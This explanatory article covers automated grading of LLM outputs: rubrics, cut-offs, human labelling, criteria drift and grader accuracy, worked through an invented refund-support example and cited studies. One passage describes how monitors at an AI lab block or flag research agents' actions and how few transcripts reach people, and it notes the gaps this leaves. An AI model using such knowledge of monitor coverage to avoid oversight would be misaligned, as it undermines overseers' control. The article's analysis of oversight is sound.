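# Machine-Run Evaluation with Human-Set Parameters: Who Does What in Checking LLM Outputs

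## What people decide and what the machine does

In machine-run evaluation with human-set parameters, an automated grader judges every text output from a large language model (LLM). The grader is usually a second LLM with written instructions. People write the criteria, choose the grader, set the required score or pass rate, and decide which outputs a person will still read. Researchers call such a grader an "LLM-as-a-judge" or an "autograder", and engineers call a test built around it an "eval".

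A machine runs the evaluation because there are too many outputs for people to read. At one minute each, a day's 10,000 customer-service replies take about 167 hours to read, a full working day for 21 people. Conventional software tests help little, because a correct reply can be worded in many ways. A language model can evaluate all 10,000 replies overnight.

A pass from the grader means only that one model, given one set of instructions, returned the word "pass". How reliably a pass indicates good output depends on the instructions and on how often the model's verdicts match those of people who know the subject.

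### One reply, from prompt to decision

In this invented example, a shop's support assistant writes 10,000 replies a day to customers who ask about refunds. The policy is a full refund within 30 days of delivery and store credit from day 31 to day 60. One customer writes that her headphones came 40 days ago and she wants her money back. Her message is the prompt. The assistant's reply, the output, wrongly promises her a full refund.

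That night the shop's software sends the grader her message, the reply, the text of the refund policy and the rubric. A rubric is the written criteria the grader must apply, together with the scale. This one has a single criterion, that the reply states the refund policy correctly, and two possible verdicts. The grader returns "fail" with a sentence of explanation and does nothing further.

People decided beforehand how the verdicts would be used. Under the shop's escalation rule, every failed reply goes to a support agent, who reads it and writes to the customer with the right terms. The software also adds up the day's verdicts and finds that 8,200 of 10,000 replies passed, or 82%. The assistant stays in service because the head of support had set the minimum pass rate at 80%. The same verdict therefore contributes to a decision about a customer and a decision about the system, and a grader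 can be good enough for one but not the other.

To estimate the quality of the grader's verdicts, the shop's staff drew 200 replies at random and labelled them without seeing the verdicts. The table compares these human reference labels with the grader's verdicts. The numbers in brackets are for the whole day.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label good | 152 (7,600) | 8 (400) | 160 (8,000) |
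| People label bad | 12 (600) | 28 (1,400) | 40 (2,000) |
| Total | 164 (8,200) | 36 (1,800) | 200 (10,000) |

The grader passed 152 of the 160 good replies, a sensitivity of 0.95, and failed 28 of the 40 bad ones, a specificity of 0.70. The example assumes that these rates, and the 80% share of good replies, hold exactly for all 10,000 replies, although estimates from a real sample of 200 would each have a margin of error. The grader would then fail 1,400 bad replies, including the one about the headphones, and pass another 600 that no one at the shop reads under this escalation rule.

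### The parameters

Parameters are everything that people fix before the grader runs. The shop had seven to settle.

| Parameter | What people decide | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | What an output must do to pass | The reply states the refund policy correctly |
| Scale | Which verdicts the grader may return | Pass or fail |
| Grader model and prompt | Which model judges, in which version, and what text it receives | One fixed version of a language model, which receives the customer's message, the reply, the policy and the rubric |
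| Cut-off | The score at which an output passes, or the pass rate at which a system may be released | A daily pass rate of 80% for the assistant to stay in service |
| Sample read by people | How many outputs people label, and how they draw them | 200 replies, drawn at random from one day |
| Escalation rule | Which outputs go to a person | Every reply that the grader fails, 1,800 a day |
| Review date | When people reopen the other settings | After three months, or sooner if the policy, the assistant or the grader model changes |

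The scale and the prompt settle cases that the criterion leaves open. Suppose a reply only asks the customer for her order number and doesn't mention the refund policy. The shop's scale allows only a pass or a fail, so if the rubric doesn't cover such replies, the grader will still return one or the other, and the shop will have a rule that nobody chose. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, recommends giving the grader another option, such as "Unknown", for when it lacks the information to judge.

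An example prompt from the British government's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) shows how much people can decide in this way. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, prints it in full except for two worked examples. The model must reason step by step and then choose one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect or no answer. It must treat the marking guidance as exhaustive and use no outside information, but it should accept synonyms and longer descriptions with the same meaning. If it is unsure whether an answer amounts to a refusal, it must record "no answer". Under this last rule, borderline cases count as neither correct nor incorrect, so someone who wanted to know how often a system reluctantly gives bad advice would have written it differently.

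### Code, models and people as graders

A language model is one of three kinds of grader in Anthropic's guide, along with code and people. Code-based graders are ordinary programs that compare strings, run tests or look up a record in a database. They are fast and cheap and return the same result every time, but they fail valid answers that their writers did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a check that marked down "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After staff fixed the bugs and put the model in a less restrictive software harness, the score rose to 95%.

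Model-based graders can handle free text and wording no one anticipated. They cost more than code, can return different verdicts on the same output, and need calibration against human graders. The guide treats human graders as the standard of quality, but they are slow and expensive. It recommends using code where possible, a model where necessary, and people sparingly, for validation.

The shop's criterion does need a model, because a program that searched replies for "30 days" would pass one that told the customer her 30 days were over but she could have a full refund anyway. Code is better for checking whether the money arrived, since one query to the payments database settles it. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools over several steps, and the guide separates the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world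 afterwards. Its example test of a refund agent covers both. A model grader checks that the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. Code checks that the ticket is closed and the refund has gone through, that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund under a set limit, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns.

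People also decide how to combine the graders' results. They can require every grader to pass, set a threshold for a weighted total, or mix the two. The shop in the constructed example avoids this decision by grading only the wording of replies, so a reply can pass even if the refund never arrives.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave grading by model its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", though they acknowledged that others had already tried it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, they wanted to compare chat assistants on open-ended questions, where rule-based programs and measures of word overlap worked poorly. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and roleplay, and had GPT-4 and other models judge the answers. The judges could compare two answers, score a single answer, or grade against a reference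 solution. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

That figure concerns which of two answers people prefer. It does not carry over to whether a reply gets a refund policy right, and the models behind it are long out of date. Two other observations from the paper are less dated because they concern the set-up. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials under the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. This is a good reason to give the shop's grader the policy text rather than rely on what the model learned about refunds in training. Zheng and colleagues also expected scores for single answers to shift more than pairwise comparisons when the judge model changes. A shop that tracks a daily pass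 rate is scoring single answers, so it has to keep the grader's version fixed. Otherwise, it may mistake the effect of a new grader for a decline in the assistant.

### Three roles for people

A team that says it keeps people involved in its evaluation can mean different kinds of work. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on the website of the University of New Hampshire's computer science department, distinguishes between correcting the grader, labelling outputs independently, and specifying what the grader should look for.

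A person who corrects the grader sees its verdict and confirms or changes it. Teams often add the changes to the grader's prompt as examples. The essay's objection is that people who have seen a verdict tend to agree with it (psychologists call this anchoring), even when it is wrong and especially under time pressure. The corrections then add the grader's own mistakes to its prompt.

Independent labelling keeps the machine's verdict from influencing people, because they grade before they see it. The team then adjusts the grader until it agrees with their labels closely enough. The complaint about this method is that it is laborious, since people must turn a long reply and a complicated rubric into a single number without help. Two people will also read the same rubric differently or overlook different things. The standard can change too, because people revise their criteria as they grade,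 which is known as criteria drift.

In the approach the essay favors, experts decide which pieces of information a good answer to each request must contain, and the model searches the outputs for them. The essay calls these pieces "nuggets" and says the technique is over two decades old. For the customer with the headphones, the nuggets might be that the period for a full refund has ended and that store credit is available until day 60. Looking for two stated facts is a narrower task than judging whether a reply is "correct", and a person who later disagrees with the verdict can see which fact is in dispute.

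The essay cites experiments to support its argument against correction, but it offers less evidence for nuggets. It reports no measurement in which nugget-based grading gives better verdicts, and its authors are developing such tools themselves. Even with a list of required facts, someone has to read and label a few outputs without the machine's help to check whether the model finds those facts when they are there. The complaint about labour is also weaker for a single factual criterion with two verdicts, like the shop's, than for an essay-length answer scored out of ten.

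The shop uses people in all three roles. A manager specified the criterion, and staff labelled 200 replies blind. The agents who read the 1,800 failures are correcting, because they know the grader has failed each reply they read. Their corrections are numerous, but they can't serve as a running measure of the grader's accuracy because they come only from failed replies and exclude the 600 bad replies that passed. The shop depends on its 200 labels for evidence of those errors.

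### Arrangements on record

Anthropic's guide describes three cases in which people and machines divide the work in much the same way, though the people involved differ. Descript, a company whose agent edits video, started with manual grading. Its product team now defines the criteria (break nothing, do what the user asked, do it well), language models apply them, and people periodically recalibrate the graders. The team behind Bolt, another agent, started evaluating later, when the product already had many users. In three months it built a system that combines code analysis, agents that test the finished apps in a browser, and model graders for matters such as whether the agent followed instructions. At Anthropic, dedicated teams own the testing infrastructure, while domain experts and product teams write most of the tasks. The guide does not give the rate of agreement between graders and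 people for any of the three, so readers cannot judge how reliable the verdicts are.

The AI Safety Institute tests what AI systems know by asking them open-ended questions, usually collecting five answers of 100 to 400 words to each. Experts write marking guidance for every question, and staff typically revise the question and guidance together through two or three rounds of trial answers. A language model then grades the answers. When the institute tests a system that is much more capable than earlier ones, or from an unfamiliar family, experts also grade about 50 of its answers in each evaluation, and staff compare their grades with the grading model's. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report agreement of 0.75 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, depending on which system's answers are being graded. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

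They also check for bias by comparing, for each source, the share of answers the experts mark correct with the share the grader marks correct. They reason that an imperfect grader can still rank systems fairly if its errors affect all of them equally. That is enough for the institute, which produces a comparison, but not for the customer with the headphones, who needs the verdict on a single reply to be right.

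Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, leaves more of the judgement to machines. The company introduced it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to gauge how much of its research and development AI performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). In *AI is now building AI*, Raj describes AL3 as AI doing large chunks of the work under close human direction, and AL4 as AI completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

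People chose that scale, and Anthropic's own models used it to rate how far one of them had led the company's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. Two careful people could also disagree about whether the same project involved "close direction" or "supervision". The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably more reliable than the 26% figure itself. A constant bias in the rater could not produce that rise by itself, though a change of rater, or of the kind of work rated, could account for part of it. The headline figure also depends on a cut-off that people picked. It is 26% at AL4 and more than 90% at AL3 or above.

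The same publication gives escalation figures for the systems that watch Anthropic's research agents. A monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Raj writes that another system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand. If both numbers describe the same stream, the system covers 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and a person reads one in every one to two million. By comparison, the invented shop sends nearly one reply in five to a person. Anthropic's ratio may be reasonable, since most agent activity is presumably routine. But these figures cover only what the monitors stopped or flagged, and nobody can estimate how much they missed without reading some of the transcripts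 that raised no flag.

Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to internal data so that they can monitor measures such as these. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early example of outside scrutiny by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

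## Choosing what to delegate and writing the criteria

In the constructed example, the shop's grader checks only whether a reply states the refund policy correctly. Suppose the staff originally wanted each reply to be short enough to read on a phone, include a working link to the returns form, state the right refund terms, use a suitable tone, and leave the customer knowing what to do next. Before anyone writes a rubric, someone has to decide which of these a program can check, which need a language model, and which should stay with people.

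### Whether to automate a check

Cost is a strong reason to automate grading. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the American research organisation RAND had GPT-4.1 grade 47 school essays in about ten seconds for $0.19. Three administrative assistants each took about five hours to grade 47 essays, which cost $300 per person at $60 an hour, and their grades were further from the experts' than the model's were. On 48 answers about biology, the model took 16 seconds and cost $0.16, while a research assistant took four hours and cost $240, with no significant difference in accuracy. Even at crowdwork rates of about $16 an hour, people would cost some 400 times as much as the model. These figures exclude the cost of the experts' own grades, which were needed to compare the model's accuracy with the assistants'.

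At the essay price, the shop could grade its 10,000 replies for about $40 a day. Paying people $60 an hour to spend a minute on each reply would cost $10,000 a day.

A team may automate whatever a machine can score and only later ask what the scores measure. *Best Practice*, a guide to automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), describes a pressure to choose qualities that machines can easily score. A convenient stand-in can then replace the quality the team cared about. The network recommends making the choice to automate an explicit step in the design and comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

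The shop could easily make this mistake. "Customers know what to do next" is hard to score from a reply, so someone might propose checking for a link to the returns form instead. The assistant's developers could then reach 100% by adding the link to every message, even for customers who can't use the form because their 60 days have run out. It helps to write down the quality, the stand-in, and at least one reply that has the stand-in without the quality. If such replies are common, the check isn't worth automating as it stands.

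| What the shop wants | Who or what checks it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| At most 120 words | Code | Counting settles it |
| A working link to the returns form | Code | A program can open the link |
| The right refund terms for this order | A model, perhaps with help from code | Correct replies vary too much in wording for code alone |
| A suitable tone | People first, then perhaps a model | Staff have to agree on what suits their customers |
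| Customers who know what to do next | People, who follow up with some customers | The text of a reply doesn't show whether the customer understood it |

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine people who build products on language models divide up checks in much this way. The participants preferred code for formatting, counts and set phrases, and a model for fuzzier criteria. Cost was one reason, but they could also read a short program and see what it did, whereas they found a grader's prompt harder to trust. Several also doubted their own grades on criteria such as word count, which people judge badly but can check exactly with code.

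A check written in code still needs an exact requirement. All nine participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the output of a system that listed the people and things mentioned in tweets. One meant that a tweet containing "#Nike" should produce no entry for Nike, while another wanted the entry without the hash sign. Both received the same program, which looked for the "#" character and so suited only the second person. Grading more outputs could not have helped the first, because every version of the program that the tool offered was based on the same misreading.

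Some checks are better split between code and a model. To judge the reply about the headphones, a grading model has to work out that day 40 falls in the store-credit period and then check whether the reply says so. The shop could instead have code subtract the delivery date from today's date, look up the remedy and pass "store credit" to the model, which then only has to compare the reply with that answer.

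When people disagree about what counts as a good output, they have to settle it themselves. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues asked six participants to write criteria for a chatbot that records patients' details at a hospital. One wanted the bot to skip expressions of sympathy and get to the point, while two others counted them as empathy. A grader could apply either rule to every conversation, but the hospital would first have to choose one.

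Disagreement between graders can be an easy way to find criteria that people may need to look at again. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two language models mark reports by AI research systems against yes-or-no criteria. The models disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing things. Low disagreement is weaker evidence that a criterion works well, since two models can make the same mistake.

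### Finding criteria by reading outputs

The manager can write "states the refund policy correctly" from the policy alone, but she can't learn from it how the assistant goes wrong. Say she reads 30 replies. Some count the 30 days from purchase instead of delivery. Others recite the whole policy without telling the customer which part applies. A few offer free return postage, which the policy doesn't mention. She has to decide how to judge each of these problems, because her one-line criterion doesn't settle it.

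Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, interviewed eight practitioners at a large technology company who were setting up a grader to compare models that write news headlines. The software had them enter criteria before seeing any headlines, which made the task hard for one participant. Others wanted several rounds of revision. They tended to begin with accuracy and turn to style later, so a first draft of the criteria may have the least detail on the qualities that are hardest to put into words.

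The number of outputs someone should read before writing criteria depends on how rare the faults are. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought the tool should make everyone "look at at least 20 examples first", but 20 is enough only for common faults. If a fault occurs in a share *f* of replies, the chance that *n* random replies contain at least one case is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 20 replies, the chance is 88% for a fault that occurs in one reply in ten, but 18% for a fault that occurs in one in a hundred, which 100 of the shop's customers would meet every day. The manager would have to read about 300 replies for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault at least once.

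People also find it easier to spot a bad output than to explain what is wrong with it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues gave participants 50 exchanges with the hospital chatbot, and they could pick out the bad ones but often couldn't say why they were bad. One participant objected to a reply containing the words "it sucks" but could say only that replies should not be like that. The researchers' tool, MetricMate, lets users drag similar outputs into groups and then proposes a criterion that might describe each group. The shop could do this nearly as well in a spreadsheet with a column for notes.

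Shankar and colleagues built their own tool, EvalGen, so that people could write criteria and test checks at the same time. A user starts from the prompt of the system under test. GPT-4 proposes criteria in plain language, and the user deletes, edits or adds to them and marks each one for code or for a model. GPT-4 then writes several versions of every check, either as short programs or as grader prompts. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs with a thumb up or down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the version that best matches those marks. A final screen gives the share of bad outputs that the checks caught and the share of good outputs that they wrongly failed. (For the shop's grader, those figures would be 70%, its specificity, and 5%, which is one minus its sensitivity.)

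To see what human choice of criteria adds, the researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that writes its criteria without human input. On 100 product descriptions, SPADE used nine checks and caught 49% of the bad outputs, while EvalGen used four and caught 73%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On data that a model had extracted from 84 conversations between doctors and patients, both caught only 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones, though EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. Some of SPADE's checks covered things nobody had asked for, such as a neutral tone. The comparison favours EvalGen somewhat because the researchers chose its criteria and two of them had also labelled the outputs, so criteria chosen by someone else might have matched the labels less well.

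### Criteria drift

The more important result came from watching people use the tool. Shankar and colleagues recruited nine volunteers through a Twitter post and gave each up to 40 minutes to build checks for the system that listed people and things in tweets. Six immediately asked the tool to write criteria, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded some outputs first.

The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output. Participants also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass those that listed mostly proper nouns. A participant who was reconsidering the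 rule on hashtags said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. The nine participants' ratings of how well the finished checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 out of 7, with an average of 3.8. The researchers attributed the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria.

If people find out what they want by grading, a list of criteria they write beforehand will be incomplete. This follows fairly directly from what the participants did. Shankar and colleagues go further and suspect that criteria may never settle, because people fitted them to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt will produce different outputs. They doubt that grading for an hour or two instead of 40 minutes would have settled the criteria, and compare graders to courts, which keep refining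 their standards as new cases arrive.

The study can't settle that point, because nobody in it graded for long enough and because nine experienced developers doing one task about tweets are a poor guide to a shop whose written policy already determines part of the answer. But the weaker claim is enough to change how a team works. The team has to read outputs before it finishes the rubric, and it should expect to read more when the assistant changes.

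"Drift" also covers changes that deserve different treatment. The participant who puzzled over hashtags had found a case the criterion didn't cover, and deciding how to handle it made the standard clearer. The two participants who changed "all" proper nouns to "most" made the standard easier to meet, and they did so after seeing how the system performed. Their original rule may have been too strict. But suppose the shop's manager notices that a third of replies don't mention store credit and then decides that mentioning it is optional. Her pass rate goes up, but her customers are no better informed. For any proposed change, she can ask whether she would have accepted it before she knew how often the assistant broke the old rule.

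Written records make such changes visible. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that evaluators may need to refine a rubric using early outputs, and asks them to document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. To measure that effect, the shop would have to grade the same replies under both the old and new wording.

Later work has mostly added cases of drift. Pan and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners, who wanted to revise their criteria repeatedly. Gebreegziabher and colleagues interviewed six people and saw criteria added or redefined when the chatbot's replies didn't fit the existing ones. The two research teams share members, so this support is less independent than it looks. The interviews also don't measure whether rubrics revised this way lead to more accurate grading.

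### Two verdicts or three

Once people know what they require, they have to choose which verdicts a grader can give. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, compared two-level verdicts with three-level ones while testing "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports, on 101 requests. People wrote 20 to 43 criteria for each request, a total of 2,593, without help from a language model. One person drafted the criteria, a reviewer sent them back until satisfied, and someone who had taken no part in the drafting made the final adjustments. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours, or slightly over an hour per criterion.

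Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 and 5 mark what a report must contain, smaller positive weights mark what would be nice to have, and negative weights penalise faults. A report's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive weights.

Nine annotators provided the human verdicts on 303 reports, and three language models graded the same reports. The scale had three levels: satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied. Sharma and colleagues also reduced it to two levels by counting "partially satisfied" as not satisfied. They measured agreement between models and people with macro F1, which averages how reliably a grader identifies each verdict. A perfect grader scores 1, and the shop's would score 0.84. The models scored between 0.72 and 0.76 on two levels and between 0.53 and 0.57 on three.

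Part of that gap comes simply from having fewer levels. Merging two verdicts erases every disagreement between them, and a grader that guessed at random among equally common verdicts would score about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. Measured from those baselines, the models covered a little under half of the distance to perfect agreement with two levels and about a third with three, so two levels still do better, but by less than the raw figures suggest. The researchers produced the two-level figures by merging verdicts given on a three-level scale, so they don't show how the models would have done with a plain yes-or-no question.

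With only two levels, the reports got no credit for half-met requirements. The score of Google's agent fell from 67.7% to 61.5%, and that of Perplexity's from 56.6% to 48.7%, though the three agents kept their order. Whether partial credit is useful depends on the requirement. If a reply correctly offers store credit but gives the wrong deadline, the customer may still turn up too late, so two levels suit a criterion like the shop's.

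Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern in 100 invented chatbot conversations. Their grader matched the reference verdict 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded scales such as helpfulness. On those scales, it was within one step of the reference in 85% to 93% of cases. They warn against ranking the two formats on this basis, because factual accuracy was the only yes-or-no criterion and may be easier to judge than helpfulness.

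The wording of criteria can matter as much as the number of levels. When Sharma and colleagues added a few short examples to each criterion, agreement on two levels rose by 1 to 3 points. When they had a language model rewrite and expand the criteria, it fell by 19 to 22 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56. They suspect that the extra text shifted the meaning and emphasis. Eight of EvalGen's nine users were pleasantly surprised by the criteria a model suggested, but users still deleted some and added their own. It is safer to use a model to remind writers of possible criteria than to let it decide the final wording.

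### One rubric or many small criteria

Dev and colleagues tested whether more elaborate instructions make LLMs better graders. They used four sets of material that experts had already scored: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology techniques, and 70 runs in which an AI agent tried to order DNA from a supplier. The graders were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a smaller "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all now well behind the leading models. The researchers measured error as the average distance from the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale's range, so an error of 0.10 on the essays' scale of 1 to 6 is about half a point.

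The simplest method puts the whole rubric into one prompt and asks for one score. In metaprompting, a language model first rewrites the rubric in greater detail. The software package DSPy searches for a better prompt by trying variants on synthetic examples. In criteria decomposition, a model splits the rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, and an optimiser sets their weights, also using synthetic examples. The list-of-items method asks a yes-or-no question about one required element per call and adds up the answers. The table gives the errors for GPT-4.1.

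| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| DSPy optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | not tested | not tested |
| List of items | not tested | not tested | 0.144 | 0.086 |

The whole rubric did best on three of the four and was negligibly worse on the essays. The more elaborate methods were also erratic. With DSPy, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.469 on the harmful requests, while GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 0.116.

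Dev and colleagues' headline result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but the comparison is with two weaker grader models that received the same single-rubric prompt. These were GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus, an older model trained for grading. The 9 to 25 points therefore measure the benefit of a stronger grader model. The evidence for a simpler rubric comes from comparisons that hold the model fixed, like those in the table.

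Rao and Callison-Burch advise the opposite. Their Autorubric software grades each criterion in a separate call by default. Citing earlier research, they argue that a grader judging several qualities at once may let its view of one affect its verdict on another, as a teacher who likes a student's style may overlook a weak argument. Separate verdicts also show which criteria the grader handles badly and which requirements the assistant fails to meet. Their main experiments don't compare separate calls with grading the whole rubric at once, so RAND's experiment is the more direct test, although it used one particular form of decomposition.

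Several features of that version may explain the conflict. Experts had given each essay one overall grade, which a split rubric has to rebuild from weighted parts, but an expert's overall impression need not be a weighted sum. The weights also came from synthetic essays. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, the arrangement of criteria used in the study had an error of 0.090 on those essays and 0.142 on the real ones, and the researchers suspect that the method overfitted the synthetic data. Finally, a language model wrote the sub-criteria. A human reviewer saw no need to change them, but Sharma and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to worry about machine-written rubric text.

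The size of the grader model may also matter. On the biology answers, asking about one item at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and helped both mini models a little, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse. Dev and colleagues think that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, and on the DNA orders all five models did worse with this method.

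A team that wants to predict one overall grade from experts should probably start with the experts' whole rubric. If people would judge the parts separately and want to know which part failed, separate criteria make more sense, preferably in those people's words. Separate criteria would suit the shop if it added tone to its rubric, because wrong terms and a rude tone need different fixes. The shop could label its 200 labelled replies for tone as well and test both arrangements on them, which would cost about $2.40 at RAND's price per essay, plus the staff's time.

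### Facts that experts list in advance

Nugget-based grading, in which the grader looks for facts that experts have listed, makes the parts as small as possible. RAND's list of items is similar, as is Rao and Callison-Burch's test on college chemistry exams. Teachers had marked 1,240 written answers to four questions against 27 yes-or-no criteria. On 819 of those decisions, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human marks 78.0% of the time. Adding five marked answers to the prompt as examples raised agreement to 80.7%, correcting 54 decisions but introducing 32 new errors. Other researchers had earlier reached 86.8% with a much older model trained on this task.

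An error rate of one fact in five compounds when an answer needs several facts. If the errors were independent, a grader that is right about 80.7% of facts would judge both facts correctly in only 65% of answers that need two. Checking whether a short reply mentions "store credit" is surely easier than judging a student's account of ionisation energies, but errors compound across any list of facts.

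A list of required facts also doesn't cover whatever else an answer says. A reply to the headphones customer could say that the refund period has ended, that store credit is available until day 60, and that the shop will refund her in full anyway. The reply would contain both required facts but mislead her about the refund. Sharma and colleagues address this with negatively weighted criteria, which penalise specific faults. Lists can also favour long answers. In the same study, longer reports from two of the three agents tended to score somewhat higher (a correlation of about 0.24 to 0.28). The researchers attribute this mostly to the extra information in longer reports, though they can't rule out a bias towards length.

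The quality of a list depends on who writes it. The writers Sharma and colleagues call experts had a strong scientific or technical background and skill in designing tests. They worked on subjects they knew, but were not specialists in each one. HealthBench, a test of health advice that Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, has a higher standard for its writers. Physicians write the criteria for each conversation, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets. Physicians also judge answers against criteria so that the researchers can compare their verdicts with the model's. Sharma and colleagues put that agreement at a macro F1 of 0.709 and describe their own 0.72 to 0.76 as higher, but the comparison is loose because the tasks, criteria and judges all differ.

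HealthBench thus relies on medical knowledge both before and after the model grades answers. The later check shows whether the model applies the criteria as a physician would. It can't reveal a danger that no criterion mentions, because the physicians doing the check judge answers against the same list. To find such gaps, someone who knows medicine has to read whole answers without using the list.

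### Rewriting the refund criterion

Suppose that the shop's first draft had read: "The reply is helpful and accurate on refunds." Two people could apply it honestly and disagree. It joins two qualities without saying what happens when a reply has only one. It leaves open whether an omission counts as inaccurate, and it doesn't tie accuracy to the order in question. After reading some replies, the manager might arrive at this:

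> The reply states the refund policy correctly. Pass it if it tells the customer what is available for this order: a full refund up to day 30 after delivery, store credit from day 31 to day 60, and nothing after that. Fail it if it names the wrong remedy, names none, or promises anything the policy does not offer. If the customer has not said when the order arrived, a reply that only asks for the delivery date passes. Ignore tone, length and spelling.

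The table applies both versions to six possible replies to the customer whose headphones arrived 40 days ago. The middle column gives one reasonable reading of the vague version, but another reader could judge several rows differently.

| Reply | "Helpful and accurate on refunds" | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "You're covered by our 60-day returns policy. Just fill in this form." | Pass | Fail: names no remedy |
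| "No refund after 30 days. Store credit only." | Fail: curt | Pass |
| "It's too late for a refund, but you can have store credit, and we'll pay the return postage." | Pass | Fail: promises postage |
| "Happy to help! When did your order arrive?" | Pass | Fail: she has already said |
| "I'm sorry, the refund period has ended. You can have store credit, and here is how to claim it." | Pass | Pass |
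| "Of course, we'll refund you in full." | Fail | Fail |

Four of the six change verdict, three for the worse and one for the better. A day's pass rate could therefore shift a lot when the wording changes, even if the assistant's replies stay the same. The staff who label replies by hand need the new wording as much as the grader does, and labels they made under the old wording no longer test the right thing.

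Under the rewritten criterion, the curt reply passes, so if the shop cares about courtesy it needs a separate criterion, and its staff have to agree on what courtesy requires. The sentence about missing dates would also let an assistant pass without ever stating the policy, as long as it answered every undated question by asking for the date. Code can count these passes, and if their share rises, someone should read a few of those conversations to the end.

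## Whether the grader applies the criteria as written

The shop manager's wording of the refund criterion affects the verdicts only if the grader model applies it. A model that passes any polite, fluent reply might match her staff's verdicts most of the time without applying the rule about promising things the policy doesn't offer. Researchers test whether a grader follows its instructions by changing the instructions and checking whether the verdicts change too.

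### How far instructions move the verdicts

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, presented at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues gave graders increasingly detailed prompts. A generic prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. Another added the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality". The full-rubric prompt also defined the criterion and described what each score meant. For comparison, the researchers calculated each text's perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model. Perplexity needs no grading prompt, and it tends to be low for text that resembles the model's training data.

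The study used eight public datasets in which people had already scored summaries, conversations, stories and solutions to reasoning problems on a total of 34 criteria. The graders had no reference answers. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the human scores, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

| Grader | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
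|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | not measured | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
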